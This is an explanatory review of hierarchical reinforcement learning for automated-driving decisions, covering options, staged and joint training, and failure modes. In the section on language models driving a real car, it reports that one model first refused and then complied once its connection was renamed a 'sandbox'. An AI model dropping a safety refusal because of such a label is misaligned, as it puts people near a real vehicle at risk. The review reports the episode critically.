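Long stretches of motorway driving are uneventful, so an agent trained in random traffic rarely meets situations in which its choice matters. Abdelhamid, Vater and Ajanovic (2025), in *Scenario-Based Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Automated Driving Decision Making*, therefore selected the training situations. Their framework, SAD-RL, gives the agent three lane choices (left, right, keep) and four speed choices (accelerate, maintain, brake, brake hard). A hand-written "pilot" turns each choice into a path and follows it, and a safety filter blocks choices that would cause a collision or take the car off the road. The agent is rewarded only for reaching the goal and penalised if the episode ends any other way.

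They generated 3,000 training scenarios of three kinds, modelled on the critical cases in the United Nations regulation for automated lane-keeping systems. In the first, the car ahead brakes; in the second, a car cuts in and then brakes; and in the third, called "cut-out", the vehicle ahead leaves the lane and reveals a car that is braking sharply. They added 300 scenarios from the highD motorway recordings and tested on separate scenarios, 200 of each generated kind and 50 recorded ones. The other vehicles follow fixed paths whatever the agent does. The table gives the percentage of test scenarios in which the agent's car reached its goal.

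| Policy | Recorded traffic | Braking | Cut-in | Cut-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always hold lane and speed | 92 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Untrained, random choices | 64 | 53 | 46 | 24.5 |
| Training on recordings only | 88 | 52 | 61.5 | 16 |
| Training on difficult generated scenarios only | 70 | 74.5 | 65.5 | 54 |
| Training on recordings and on easy and difficult generated scenarios | 82 | 94.5 | 69.5 | 75 |

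The choice of training scenarios made a large difference. The agent trained only on recordings did worse than choosing at random in the cut-out scenarios. Adding easy scenarios and recordings to the difficult ones improved the results in every column, including those for the difficult scenarios. But in recorded traffic, no learned agent beat the policy of doing nothing. The best one trailed it by four percentage points, which is two scenarios in the small recorded test set.

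The row for random choices shows how much the fixed lower layer contributes. An untrained agent reaches the goal in about half of the braking and cut-in scenarios, because the pilot keeps the car on the road and the filter blocks some of the worst choices. This matters when comparing the hierarchical agent with a flat one. Abdelhamid and colleagues removed the pilot, so that the policy controlled steering and acceleration directly, and trained it on a single braking scenario for a million steps. It never reached the goal, and by the end almost every episode finished off the road. On the same scenario, the hierarchical agent reached the goal in more than 95 per cent of episodes after 200,000 steps.

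This is weak evidence for hierarchy itself. The flat agent also lost the sideways part of the safety filter, which does not work without the pilot, and it had to learn lane-keeping from a reward it received only on reaching the goal. The hierarchy did not guarantee success either. Abdelhamid and colleagues trained four algorithms on the templates in that one scenario, and only advantage actor-critic (A2C), a simpler relative of PPO, exceeded 95 per cent success. DQN stayed below 45 per cent, and PPO and a variant of DQN stayed below 1 per cent.

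### Six options on a simulated highway

De Cooman and Suykens provide a better-controlled comparison. They wrote six options for a three-lane highway, each with a target speed and a target sideways position.

| Option | Target | May start | Ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | slow down as fast as the safety limits allow, same sideways position | always | after one time step |
| Maintain | present speed and position | if safe | after one time step |
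| Slower, faster | next multiple of 2 m/s down or up | if the new speed is safe | within 0.01 m/s of the target, or when the target becomes unsafe |
| Lane change left, right | nearest lane centre on that side | if that centre is at least 5 cm away, the speed is at least 3 m/s and the move is safe | within 5 cm of the centre, below 3 m/s, or when the move becomes unsafe |

The emergency option guarantees that the list is never empty. The 3 m/s limit prevents a lane change from taking too long when the car is barely moving. The fixed targets keep the options Markov, as intra-option learning requires. "Safe" refers to a braking criterion, which De Cooman and Suykens also impose on the flat policy.

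They built three upper levels on these options. The single version runs one of the six options at a time, so the car holds its speed throughout a lane change. The combined version runs one speed option and one sideways option together, so the car can accelerate while it pulls out. The hybrid version chooses among the sideways options but sets a continuous change of speed at every time step. Its speed control is therefore flat, and only its lane changes are hierarchical.

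At every step, their flat policy sends a desired change of speed and a desired sideways shift to the same motion controllers that the options use. No agent has to learn to keep the car stable, so the comparison isolates the choice of manoeuvre much better than the SAD-RL experiment does. They trained the flat policy with a version of TD3 that discourages jerky commands, and ran each of the four designs with ten different random seeds.

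| Policy | Upper-level output | Training time | Lane changes in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | speed change and sideways shift at every step | shortest | highly variable, often too abrupt |
| Single | one option | about 10% longer | about 5 s, at constant speed |
| Combined | one speed option and one sideways option | about 20% longer | about 5 s |
| Hybrid | speed change at every step and one sideways option | about 30% longer | about 5 s |

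The hybrid version reached the highest average reward in training and varied least between its ten runs. It took about 200,000 time steps to settle, no fewer than the flat policy. The single version learned much more slowly and might not have finished learning by the end of training. Options did not speed up learning here, although faster learning is a main argument for them. One likely reason is that all three hierarchical versions use intra-option learning, which gives up the updates across many time steps that option-to-option learning makes. The longer training times are for code that De Cooman and Suykens say they could still optimise.

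The tests used the best of the ten runs of each design, so the results describe a good run of each design, not a typical one. In traffic from very light to dense, all four policies performed about equally, and all outperformed a cautious driver that follows IDM and MOBIL. In traffic denser than any in training, the flat and hybrid policies seemed slightly better than the other two. Both control speed continuously, which may help more in congestion than the lane-change options do.

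The designs differ most clearly in their lane changes. Under all three hierarchical policies, lane changes consistently took about five seconds, and the car moved over gradually without overshooting the lane centre. Under the flat policy, their duration varied widely, even though training penalised jerky commands. The consistency of the hierarchical policies was expected because the designers wrote the five-second duration into the options. The reward also gave the flat policy little reason to change lanes slowly. It includes penalties for following too closely, driving at the wrong speed, being away from the lane centre and not keeping right, and a quick lane change reduces the time spent away from a lane centre. A different reward might have narrowed the gap, but the designer would have had to find a penalty that produces five-second lane changes, whereas an option lets the designer set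 the duration directly.

In a separate test with one slower car to overtake, the single and combined policies changed speed in visible jumps because their speed options are 2 m/s apart. The hybrid policy had the smoothest speed and path. The combined policy overtook slightly faster than the single one because it can accelerate while changing lanes, and it changed speed during about half of its lane changes.

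None of the four policies crashed in training or evaluation. This was because of the braking criterion, so crash counts cannot be used to compare hierarchical policies with flat ones. The lack of crashes also depends on the simulator, in which the other cars follow fixed, deterministic rules.

Options also make an agent easier to inspect. An engineer can log which option is active at every moment, whereas a flat policy's log would contain only speed and position commands. By checking which options were active, De Cooman and Suykens found that their trained policies slightly preferred the emergency option when they only needed to stay in the lane, because the emergency and maintain options usually have the same sideways effect. They propose correcting this with a small penalty for using the emergency option.

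### What the fixed controller costs

De Cooman and Suykens count the fixed list of options as an advantage, since the car will never perform a strange manoeuvre that nobody has approved. But the car also can't perform a useful manoeuvre that the programmer left out. None of their six options lets it shift within its lane to make room for a motorcycle, or change lanes in less than about five seconds.

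Test results can leave out situations that a fixed controller cannot handle. Abdelhamid and colleagues removed every scenario that would require a lane change with less than 6.5 seconds to decide and complete it, because their pilot could not manage one in that time. A car at 120 km/h covers 217 metres in 6.5 seconds, so if a stationary obstacle appears closer than that, the agent can brake but has no time to steer around it. A human driver might swerve, and a flat policy could at least try. The success rates of SAD-RL exclude these emergencies, so they don't measure performance in the cases where the hierarchical design is at the greatest disadvantage.

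The controller also cannot adapt a manoeuvre to the reason it was chosen. In the overtaking example, a car 100 metres behind the truck closes by 56 metres during a five-second lane change, leaving 44 metres to spare. If the left lane becomes free only when the car is 50 metres behind, the car would draw level with the truck after 4.5 seconds, before the lane change is complete. A driver would move over more quickly. The high-level policy cannot change the controller, so it can only decline the lane change and brake, or learn to start it earlier next time. De Cooman and Suykens suggest a lane change with an adjustable duration as a next step. Another solution is to make the lower level learn as well.

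The learned values also depend on the controller used in training. The value of "change lane" is the expected reward of changing lanes the way that controller does it. If engineers replace it with a gentler one that takes eight seconds to change lanes, the old value is wrong, and the high-level policy will start lane changes in gaps that are now too short. A wet road or a heavy load can have the same effect even if the controller's code stays the same.

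How firmly the car commits to a manoeuvre also matters. De Cooman and Suykens let lane changes end early only when they became unsafe. In smaller experiments, they let the agent abandon a manoeuvre whenever another looked better, and it frequently broke off its lane changes. They recommend a deliberation cost to prevent this.

### General language models as the upper level

A general-purpose language model can also serve as the upper level, issuing commands instead of choosing options. In *DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, September 2026), such models drive a real Toyota Corolla around a course of traffic cones in a car park, with a person at the wheel ready to brake. The models had no special training for driving. According to the Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体, in *不用专门训练自动驾驶，GPT-6 Astra已经能开真车了？* (2026), the model receives camera images and the car's speed and steering angle,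 and replies with a direction, a speed and a duration. The open-source driver-assistance software openpilot then steers, accelerates and brakes.

Each model had up to three attempts in one continuous conversation, so it could use what went wrong in earlier attempts. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was the only model to complete the course. It got 49 per cent of the way on its first attempt and finished on its second, covering 134.7 metres in 5 minutes 22 seconds. The best attempts of Claude Fable 5.1, Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 45, 11 and 6 per cent.

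Astra's successful run took 24 commands, about one every 13 seconds, so each decision lasted longer than a typical lane change. The delay causes problems that a small Q-network doesn't have. 新智元 explains in *刚刚，GPT-6开真车考过了科目二！* that the car keeps following the last command while the model computes the next one. At the test's speed limit of 3.5 m/s, a five-second delay means driving 17.5 metres on old information. At motorway speed it would mean more than 160 metres. The report also says that Astra at first refused to send commands to a real car, and that the turning point came when the researchers renamed the connection "DrivingBench Sandbox". An upper level that responds to ordinary language can also respond to labels that should make no difference to the driving.

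Reinforcement learning could train a language model in this position like any other high-level policy, by treating each command as an option. The main obstacle would be the number of decisions. Astra's 24 commands cost $7.74 at list prices, or about 32 cents each. The Ford agent needed up to 400,000 decisions before its reward levelled off, and at that price they would cost about $130,000. A model that can already follow a row of cones should need far fewer decisions, and a smaller model would make each one cheaper.

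## Learned policies at both levels

A hand-written lane change takes five seconds whether or not the gap behind is closing. A learned lower level could adapt to the gap, but the two levels then depend on each other. The upper level can learn which choices are good only if the lower level carries them out properly, and the lower level needs sensible choices to practise on. Some researchers train the levels one after the other, which avoids most of this problem. Others train both together, which needs extra safeguards but lets each level adjust to the other.

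### Stopping or passing at a yellow light

*Deep Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving with Distinct Behaviors* (Chen, Wang and Tomizuka, 2018) trains the lower level first. The simulated car approaches a traffic light at 8 to 12 m/s, starting 5 to 60 metres from the line, with no other traffic. The light stays yellow for three seconds. The agent sets only the acceleration, between −5 and 3 m/s², 50 times a second.

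One network learned to stop before the line, and another learned to cross it before the light turned red, each with its own reward. A third network then learned in only 150 training iterations which of the two to call. A flat network that had to produce the acceleration directly still had a clearly lower average return after 5,000 iterations.

Chen and colleagues then ran both agents from 500 random starting situations, four times each. The hierarchical agent's accelerations formed two groups, one for braking and one for passing. The flat agent's accelerations fell between them, and it often crossed the stop line after the light had turned red. The researchers conclude that the flat agent had settled on always trying to pass.

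The figure of 150 iterations excludes the training of the lower level. Each sub-policy took 2,000 iterations, so the hierarchical agent needed 4,150 in all, only 17 per cent fewer than the flat one. Each sub-policy iteration covered 200 simulated approaches, which gave each sub-policy 400,000 attempts at a single task. The hierarchical agent's main advantage in this experiment was its better final policy. The sub-policies can also be used for other tasks without retraining, though Chen and colleagues did not test this.

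### The trouble with averaging

Chen and colleagues argue that a neural network tends to be a smooth mapping, so it gives similar commands in similar situations. This is a handicap when two very different commands are both good but anything in between is bad, as can happen when a light turns yellow while the car is 27 metres from the stop line and travelling at 10 m/s.

| Constant acceleration | When the light turns red, 3 s later | Result |
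|---|---|---|
| −5 m/s² | stationary, 17 m before the line | stops in time |
| +3 m/s² | 16.5 m past the line at 19 m/s | clears the line |
| −1 m/s² (the average) | 1.5 m before the line at 7 m/s | runs the red light |

At 7 m/s the car needs 4.9 metres to stop even at full braking, so it can't avoid crossing on red. The compromise is worse than holding speed, which would let the car clear the line by 3 metres. Any constant braking between about 0.7 and 1.9 m/s² also makes the car cross on red.

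The argument has a weak point, because a flat network can represent a sharp switch. If $s$ is the distance to the line in metres and $s_0$ the distance at which the car should change its mind, the formula

$$a = -5 + 8\,\sigma\bigl(10\,(s_0 - s)\bigr)$$

does it with one output unit. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ rises from 0 to 1, and the acceleration falls from 2.9 to −4.9 m/s² within one metre of road. The networks of Chen and colleagues end in just such a sigmoid. The flat policy doesn't need to remember its decision either. After one second of braking the car is doing 5 m/s and is 19.5 metres from the line, and after one second of acceleration it is doing 13 m/s and is 15.5 metres away. The speed alone is enough to tell it which course it is on.

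The hard part is learning the switch. Suppose the flat policy currently brakes at 1 m/s² and explores by adding random noise, with a standard deviation of 1 m/s², to each command. Over 150 commands the noise mostly cancels out, typically shifting the car's final position by only about 0.4 metres, so the car would make up the missing 1.5 metres in roughly one run in 5,000. The chooser explores by trying "pass" instead of "stop", and each trial is a complete manoeuvre.

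The reward makes learning harder for the flat agent. When the light turns red, the agent receives a penalty proportional to its speed divided by its remaining distance to the line. A car that starts 55 metres away at 10 m/s can't pass in time. At full acceleration it ends 11.5 metres short at 19 m/s, a penalty of 1.7 before weighting, so it should learn to brake. But a car that starts 40 metres away can pass only by accelerating hard. If learning to brake from 55 metres also lowers this car's acceleration from 3 to 2 m/s², it ends one metre short at 16 m/s, a penalty of 16. A network that generalises smoothly may therefore learn that easing off is a mistake at any distance, which would fit the behaviour that Chen and colleagues saw. The sub-policies had a gentler penalty, based on the distance by which the car missed its own target, so some of the hierarchical agent's advantage may come from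 that reward.

### A junction with three hazards

*Adaptive Decision Making at the Intersection for Autonomous Vehicles* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2022) repeats the smooth-mapping argument and tests it in more complicated traffic. At a simulated junction in CARLA, the car may meet vehicles changing lanes, then oncoming traffic during a left turn, then vehicles turning around. The agent controls the accelerator and brake, and a hand-written controller steers. The hierarchical agent has a separately trained policy for each hazard and a learned chooser above them. It reached the goal in 40 per cent of test runs, against 28 per cent for a flat DDPG agent with the same network design.

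Both results are poor. A table-based learner that had learned almost nothing reached the goal in 27 per cent of runs because it drove very slowly and happened to avoid the other cars.

The hierarchical agent's advantage seems to arise at the first hazard. Its success rates at the three hazards were 71, 68 and 40 per cent, compared with 50, 49 and 28 per cent for the flat agent. If these are running totals, as the identical figures for the last hazard and the goal suggest, 56 per cent of the cars that passed the first hazard reached the goal under either agent. The order of training may explain the difference. Both agents practised the hazards one after another, so the single flat network could lose an earlier skill while learning the next, whereas the hierarchical agent's separate networks could not overwrite one another. When all three hazards appeared together, the flat agent needed about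 500 more training epochs to reach the level at which the hierarchical agent began. Training the flat agent on a mixture of hazards from the start might have avoided the problem.

### Staged training on the motorway

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Self-Driving Decision-Making without Reliance on Labeled Driving Data* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2020) applied the same approach to a simulated two-lane highway. The car starts in either lane and must reach a destination 500 to 1,000 metres ahead as fast as the rules allow. Three manoeuvre policies learned to drive in lane, change left and change right. Each has one network for steering and one for acceleration, because the two are relatively independent. The lane-keeping networks settled after about 30 epochs of 1,000 updates each for steering and 50 for acceleration. Duan and colleagues attribute the difference partly to delay, since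 a steering mistake can take the car over the lane line within 20 time steps, while a poor choice of acceleration may take hundreds of steps to cause a crash. The lane-change policies took about 60 epochs, and the master policy above all three then settled after about 10.

Duan and colleagues also trained flat steering and acceleration policies with a reward similar to the master policy's. In 20 test simulations, the flat agent took about 25 per cent longer than the hierarchical agent because it never learned to use the fast lane. They explain that it often crashed while changing lanes during training, so it learned to stay in its lane.

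The reward makes staying in the slow lane sensible for an agent that is still learning. The agent earns 1 at every step in the fast lane and 0.5 in the slow lane, and a crash ends the episode. With a discount factor of 0.99, staying in the slow lane is worth $0.5/0.01 = 50$, and being in the fast lane is worth 100. A lane change therefore increases the expected return only if the car survives it more than half the time. The 200 points for reaching the destination add less than 0.2 when it is 18 seconds away, at 40 steps a second. A flat agent that crashes in most of its early attempts gets a higher return by giving up lane changes, and then it gets no more practice at them. The lane-change policies earned 100 for each success and lost 100 for each failure, so they had an incentive to keep trying until they were good at it.

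The upper level can also be trained first. Zhang, Yurtsever and Redmill (2025), in *Extensive Exploration in Complex Traffic Scenarios using Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, did this with a hand-written planner as the lower level, so that a poorly performing lower level could not disrupt the upper level's training. The upper level picks a target lane and a target speed. In this first stage, it could set a new target only after the car had come within 0.3 metres of the lane centre and 0.3 m/s of the target speed. A learned network then replaced the planner and was trained under the finished upper level, choosing among nine combinations of steering and acceleration. Its reward came from the driving task, with nothing extra for following the upper level's targets.

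The agent was tested in a "trap" in highway-env. The car starts in the far-left lane behind a slow vehicle, with a second slow vehicle alongside in the next lane. To escape, it must brake, which lowers its reward, and then change lanes twice.

| Over 300 test episodes | Flat | Hierarchical |
|---|---|---|
| Escaped the trap | 0% | 97.67% |
| Had an accident | 0% | 2.33% |
| Average speed | 10.3 m/s | 13.4 m/s |
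| Average distance per episode | 257 m | 332 m |

The hierarchical agent escaped 293 times and had seven accidents in about 100 kilometres, far too many for a car on a road. The flat agent followed the slow car every time and never had an accident. The hierarchical agent was less consistent in training than in the test, escaping 60 per cent of the time in the last 50 training episodes, averaged over five runs.

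Zhang and colleagues tested whether the flat agent had explored too little by making it act at random more often at the start of training, or for longer, but it still almost never escaped. They kept the discount factor at 0.8 per step. A reward nine steps away then counts for 13 per cent of its value, which gives a flat agent little reason to brake now for a clear road later. A flat agent with a higher discount factor might have done better.

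During the tests, the upper level set a new target at every step. The agent had to keep to its choices only in the first stage of training, so the experiment mainly compares training methods.

Staged training has its own weakness, because each level may later be paired with a different counterpart from the one it trained with. *Online Self-Training for Co-Adaptation in Hierarchical Diffusion Policies* (2026), a robotics paper, describes a "coupling mismatch" in which both levels are well trained and the system still fails. The planner produces goals that are useful but beyond the controller's abilities, and the controller has had little training on the goals this planner produces.

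### Why joint training is unstable

When both levels learn at once, the same target from the upper level leads to different results as the lower level improves, and good targets look bad while the lower level is untrained. Nachum, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, call this a non-stationary problem, meaning that the rules of the upper level's decision process keep changing. It does most harm to algorithms that learn from stored experience, such as DQN, DDPG and TD3, because an early failure stays in memory as evidence against a choice that has since become good.

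The simplest remedy is to discard old experience. PPO already does this, but it requires much more driving as a result. *MATCH* (2026), a system for robots that follow written directions, combines this with staged training. Its planner first learns by imitation above a frozen lower level, so that it encounters the states a real controller produces. Both levels then train together with PPO on the same full episodes, which are used once and discarded. *MATCH* reserves 20 per cent of the training episodes for this last stage, so that the planner doesn't practise on routes it has already imitated. *HILONet* (2020) makes milder changes with the same aim, updating the upper level less often and giving it a smaller memory so that outdated examples drop out sooner.

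Nachum and colleagues reuse old experience by relabelling it. Suppose the upper level once set the left lane as the target, but the poorly trained lower level moved the car only one metre to the left. The program stores this example under whichever of ten candidate targets would make the current lower level's steering commands closest to the recorded ones. The candidates are the original target, the change of position the car achieved, and eight random targets near that change. With this correction, simulated four-legged robots learned to push blocks aside and reach a goal from a few million samples, equivalent to a few days of real time.

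*Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight* (Levy et al., 2017) relabels stored experience by replacing the upper level's target with the state the lower level actually reached. Each upper level can then learn as if the level below were already perfect, and so no longer changing during training. *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (2023) objects that the new target fits the old lower level that produced the data, and that the current one might respond to it differently.

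The method has another weakness in traffic. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Timed Subgoals* (2021) shows that the instability returns when the surroundings move by themselves. An untrained lower level may need ten seconds to reach the left lane, while a trained one needs only five. Both reach the target, but a gap between two other cars that was open after five seconds may have closed after ten. In that case the label is correct for the ego vehicle but wrong for the other cars. Giving each target an arrival time, as the title suggests, removes that ambiguity.

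*Senna-2* (2026) applies a related idea to driving, with a general vision-language model as the upper level and a learned path planner below it. Training uses recorded clips of dense, risky traffic, rebuilt as three-dimensional scenes in which the car can drive freely. The planner improves first, with rewards for safety and efficiency. The system then identifies the manoeuvre that the improved path represents and trains the language model to choose it. The upper level therefore learns to choose manoeuvres that the planner already performs well, which keeps the two levels consistent but gives the upper level little chance to find a better plan of its own.

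### Deciding which level made the mistake

When a two-level agent fails, its designer also has to decide which level to penalise. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Method for Autonomous Vehicle Behavior Planning* (Qiao, Tyree and colleagues, 2019) studies a car that must stop at a stop line behind a random number of other cars. The upper level learns to choose between "stop at the line" and "follow the car in front", while the lower level learns at the same time to choose throttle or brake.

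The reward formulas penalize the level responsible for a failure, which depends on the sub-goal. If the agent was following the car in front and ran over the stop line, the upper level is penalized for choosing the wrong sub-goal, since the lower level carried it out correctly. If the agent was following the car in front and hit it, the lower level is penalized. Both levels receive the final reward only if the car stops correctly. (The published pseudocode swaps the two penalties, which looks like a mistake.) When the lower level trains on stored experiences, those in which the upper level's estimate was badly wrong get less weight, since the lower level could learn little from carrying out a mistaken choice.

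Over 100 simulated cases, the agent succeeded in 93 per cent, against 86 per cent for the best of four hand-written rules for choosing the sub-goal. More importantly, the rule led to a collision in 14 per cent of cases, whereas the learned agent never collided and failed only by not stopping at the line, in 7 per cent. However, the agent drove much less smoothly, with a penalty for jerky driving about nine times as large. Qiao and colleagues also set up a flat double DQN, but their table of results compares the hierarchical agent only with the rules.

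### Guidance every second, control every tenth of a second

In *Multi-Timescale Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Unified Behavior and Control of Autonomous Driving* (2025), Jin, Li and colleagues trained both levels together on a three-lane road in highway-env and compared the resulting agent with six other methods. The same group's earlier design, described in *Hybrid Action Based Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Objective Compatible Autonomous Driving* (2025), used a single agent that chose a lane, a distance and an acceleration at every step, while a hand-written formula controlled the steering. The newer agent splits these decisions between two networks that run at different rates.

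Once a second, the upper level receives the state of the ego vehicle and of up to six cars around it. One network proposes a target distance for each of the three lane choices (left, stay, right). A second network estimates the value of each pair of lane and distance, and the agent chooses the pair with the highest value. A risk check, one of the safety filters, may replace that choice. The program then draws a smooth curve from the car's position to the target point and passes a series of points along it to the lower level as guidance.

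Every tenth of a second, the lower level receives the same traffic information plus the guidance points and outputs a steering angle of up to 30 degrees either way and an acceleration between −3 and 3 m/s². It normally does this ten times before new guidance arrives. The guidance ends early if the car crashes, leaves the road, or the risk rises sharply.

The program also has to update the guidance between the upper level's decisions. Suppose the target is 60 metres ahead and 4 metres to the left. After the car moves 12 metres forward and 1 metre left, the program changes the target to 48 metres ahead and 3 metres to the left. Nachum and colleagues use the same subtraction for their robots. On a road with lanes, the program also has to change "one lane to the left" to "keep this lane" as soon as the car crosses the line, even if the upper level's next decision isn't due yet. Otherwise, the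 lower level would have to learn that the same instruction sometimes means "move over" and sometimes "stay".

Both levels learn from one reward, which covers speed, smooth control, risk and crashes. The upper level receives the average of the lower level's rewards over each one-second period of ten steps. It receives the crash penalty in full, because averaging would shrink a penalty of 10 at one step to 1. Sharing the reward prevents the lower level from reaching its target in a way that harms the whole task.

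Jin and colleagues do not describe relabelling old upper-level experience, so they rely on this shared reward and on the guidance to keep the levels coordinated. Their upper-level equation also differs from the semi-Markov form. It averages the rewards and applies the discount once per decision, whatever the duration, so guidance that ends after 0.3 seconds counts as much as guidance that lasts a full second. In training over five random seeds, the reward of every method levelled off within 1,800 episodes.

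### The results, and what the collision rates can mean

Jin and colleagues tested each method in 100 episodes of at most 100 seconds. The table gives all their averages for highway-env. "Steering" and "acceleration" are average absolute values, so lower values mean calmer driving. "Off centre" is the distance from the lane's centre line, and the last two columns give the time to collision with the vehicle ahead in the target lane and in the car's own lane.

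| Method | Reward | Speed (m/s) | Lane changes per episode | Steering (rad) | Acceleration (m/s²) | Off centre (m) | Collision rate | Target lane (s) | Own lane (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat PPO | 68.22 | 8.87 | 1.11 | 0.086 | 0.98 | 0.22 | 0.01% | 9.14 | 9.19 |
| Learned manoeuvre, fixed controller (Gen-H-RL) | 72.65 | 10.43 | 6.22 | 0.022 | 0.42 | 0.09 | 0.33% | 7.67 | 7.13 |
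| Two learned levels, same time step (Class-HRL) | 73.20 | 9.99 | 5.68 | 0.044 | 0.59 | 0.12 | 0.29% | 7.42 | 7.51 |
| One agent, path and control together (RL-PTA) | 81.37 | 11.21 | 7.89 | 0.024 | 0.54 | 0.13 | 0.10% | 9.10 | 8.87 |
| Two time scales, list of manoeuvres (MHRL-I) | 78.91 | 11.03 | 7.62 | 0.039 | 0.49 | 0.12 | 0.09% | 9.05 | 8.93 |
| Two time scales, path points (Skill-Critic) | 79.26 | 11.15 | 7.15 | 0.023 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.11% | 8.89 | 8.73 |
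| Jin and colleagues, no risk check | 84.99 | 12.68 | 8.19 | 0.012 | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.07% | 9.14 | 9.15 |
| Jin and colleagues, full method | 89.14 | 12.61 | 8.03 | 0.013 | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0.03% | 9.36 | 9.03 |

The full method had the highest reward and drove 42 per cent faster and far more smoothly than flat PPO. Flat PPO was slow, at about 32 km/h, and changed lanes about once per episode, but it collided least. Jin and colleagues call it over-conservative and leave it out when they state their safety gains, so their 66.7 per cent reduction in collisions is relative to the best of the other hierarchical methods.

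Learning at the lower level appears to help. The MHRL-I and Gen-H-RL agents both choose from a list of manoeuvres once a second, but MHRL-I has a learned lower level and Gen-H-RL has a fixed controller. MHRL-I scored 6 points more and had about a quarter as many collisions, though it steered less calmly (0.039 against 0.022 radians). Learning both levels was not enough by itself, since Class-HRL, in which both levels decide at the same rate, scored barely more than Gen-H-RL. The agents also differ in other details, so these comparisons are only rough.

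Jin and colleagues never define the collision rate. It can't be a share of the 100 test episodes, because the smallest share above zero would be 1 per cent, and a rate of 0.01 per cent would need 10,000 episodes. The figures may be fractions with a percentage sign added by mistake, so that 0.33 means 33 episodes out of 100. They may instead be collisions per second of driving. The episodes last up to 100 seconds each, which makes at most 10,000 seconds in total, and 0.33 per cent of that is also 33 collisions. Collisions per control step would not work, because there are up to 100,000 steps, and 0.33 per cent of that would be 330 collisions in 100 episodes.

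Under both plausible readings, flat PPO had roughly one crash, the simplest hierarchy 33 and the full method three. If either reading is right, the difference between flat PPO and the full method is far too small to show which is safer, and the simplest hierarchy crashed in about a third of its episodes. The ratios between the methods hold under both readings, but the percentages cannot be reliably compared with those from other studies.

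The results on recorded highD traffic, which is less dense, were closer. Flat PPO scored 81.6 at 10.2 m/s, and the full method scored 96.8 at 16.1 m/s. Both had a collision rate of 0.02 per cent. The five best methods all scored between 94.9 and 96.8, with standard deviations of 5.5 to 9, so this test can't rank them.

### Three levels

Some designs add a middle level. *Action and Trajectory Planning for Urban Autonomous Driving with Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Fan and Wang, 2023) presents atHRL, in which a learned policy chooses an intention (left, straight on or right) and a learned planner below it sets a single target point and a speed. A hand-written controller turns the point and speed into steering and throttle. The planner receives the intention only as an extra input and may depart from it. Both learned levels use DDPG and train together.

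Lu and colleagues tested the method on three CARLA town maps with 100 other vehicles, after 10,000 steps of random driving and 30,000 of training. On the most complex map, it had a higher average reward and speed than a flat DDPG agent, a two-level version without the intention level, and a hierarchical DQN that picks from a fixed list. They report these results only as graphs. The comparison with the two-level version is the most useful because it suggests that the intention level improves performance.

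The flat agent is a weaker comparison because it had to learn to steer, while atHRL had a controller that could already steer. Thirty thousand steps is also a short training run, given that the flat policy of De Cooman and Suykens took about 200,000 to converge with ready-made motion controllers beneath it. Although atHRL has three levels, it picks a new intention and a new target at every step, so none of its decisions lasts longer than a flat agent's would.

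## How layered drivers fail

The three-level atHRL agent picks a new target at every step, so it can't get stuck with an outdated one. An agent that commits to a manoeuvre for several seconds drives more steadily, but it may keep following its plan after the traffic has changed. In any layered agent, one level can also wrongly predict what another will do. Researchers have diagnosed few of these failures in driving agents. Much of the best evidence comes from simulated robots and small grid worlds, where the experimenter can compute the right action in every position.

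### A choice held too long

Suppose the ego vehicle starts a lane change at 30 m/s, 25 metres behind a car travelling at the same speed. At that moment the car ahead brakes at 4 m/s². If the ego vehicle keeps its speed until the manoeuvre ends, the gap shrinks by $2t^2$ metres in $t$ seconds and closes after about 3.5 seconds.

Whether the cars collide depends on how far the ego vehicle has moved sideways by then, so a slower lane change is more dangerous if nothing can interrupt it. With a smooth S-shaped path, a lane 3.5 metres wide and cars 1.8 metres wide, an ego vehicle making a five-second lane change has moved about 3 metres and passes with a metre to spare. If the lane change takes 7.6 seconds, the average for leftward lane changes on the German motorway, the ego vehicle has moved only 1.5 metres and hits the other car at a closing speed of 14 m/s.

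If the agent abandons the lane change after $t$ seconds and brakes at 6 m/s², it has already lost $2t^2$ metres of its gap to the car ahead and is closing at $4t$ m/s. Because it brakes 2 m/s² harder than that car, it loses another $4t^2$ metres before the closing speed reaches zero, for a total of $6t^2$ metres.

| Ego vehicle starts braking after | Gap lost | Smallest gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 0.06 m | 24.9 m |
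| 0.5 s | 1.5 m | 23.5 m |
| 1 s | 6 m | 19 m |
| 2 s | 24 m | 1 m |
| 3 s | all 25 m | collision at 11 m/s |

An agent that reconsiders its decision once a second, like Jin and colleagues' agent, copes well, but one that reconsiders every two seconds barely avoids a crash, even with perfect information and brakes that respond instantly.

When several agents share a task and each runs its options to the end, each one reacts late to what the others do. *Multi-agent Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Termination* (2019) calls this the delayed response problem and lets agents end an option early, depending on the current state. This approach outperformed the other methods in simulated multi-agent pursuit and taxi tasks. The paper leaves junctions and highways to future work, so it offers no evidence from traffic.

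### Interruption and its cost

The simplest way to interrupt an option is to check at fixed intervals whether another choice has become better. Klissarov and colleagues describe the interval as an adjustable setting. The agent always finishes an option if the interval is as long as the option, and reconsiders at every step if the interval is one step. The proof that interruption never makes a policy worse applies to fixed options. While the agent is still learning its options, unrestricted interruption can shrink them to single steps.

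Safety-based termination is more selective, because it interrupts a manoeuvre only when a measure of danger crosses a threshold. De Cooman and Suykens end an option when the following car could no longer stop safely if both cars braked as hard as they can. In the example above, with maximum braking of 6 m/s² and a safe distance of 2 metres, this happens after 1.1 seconds. The ego vehicle then loses about 7 metres and stays well clear.

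Jin and colleagues recompute the risk ten times a second and ask the upper level for new guidance if the risk has risen above a limit since it last issued guidance. Requiring the risk to start below the limit probably stops the agent from changing its plan ten times a second in traffic where every choice is risky. However, guidance that starts above the limit normally runs for its full second, and only the lower level's corrections can reduce the danger. The researchers tested their safety mechanism only as a whole, so the contribution of replacing guidance early is unknown.

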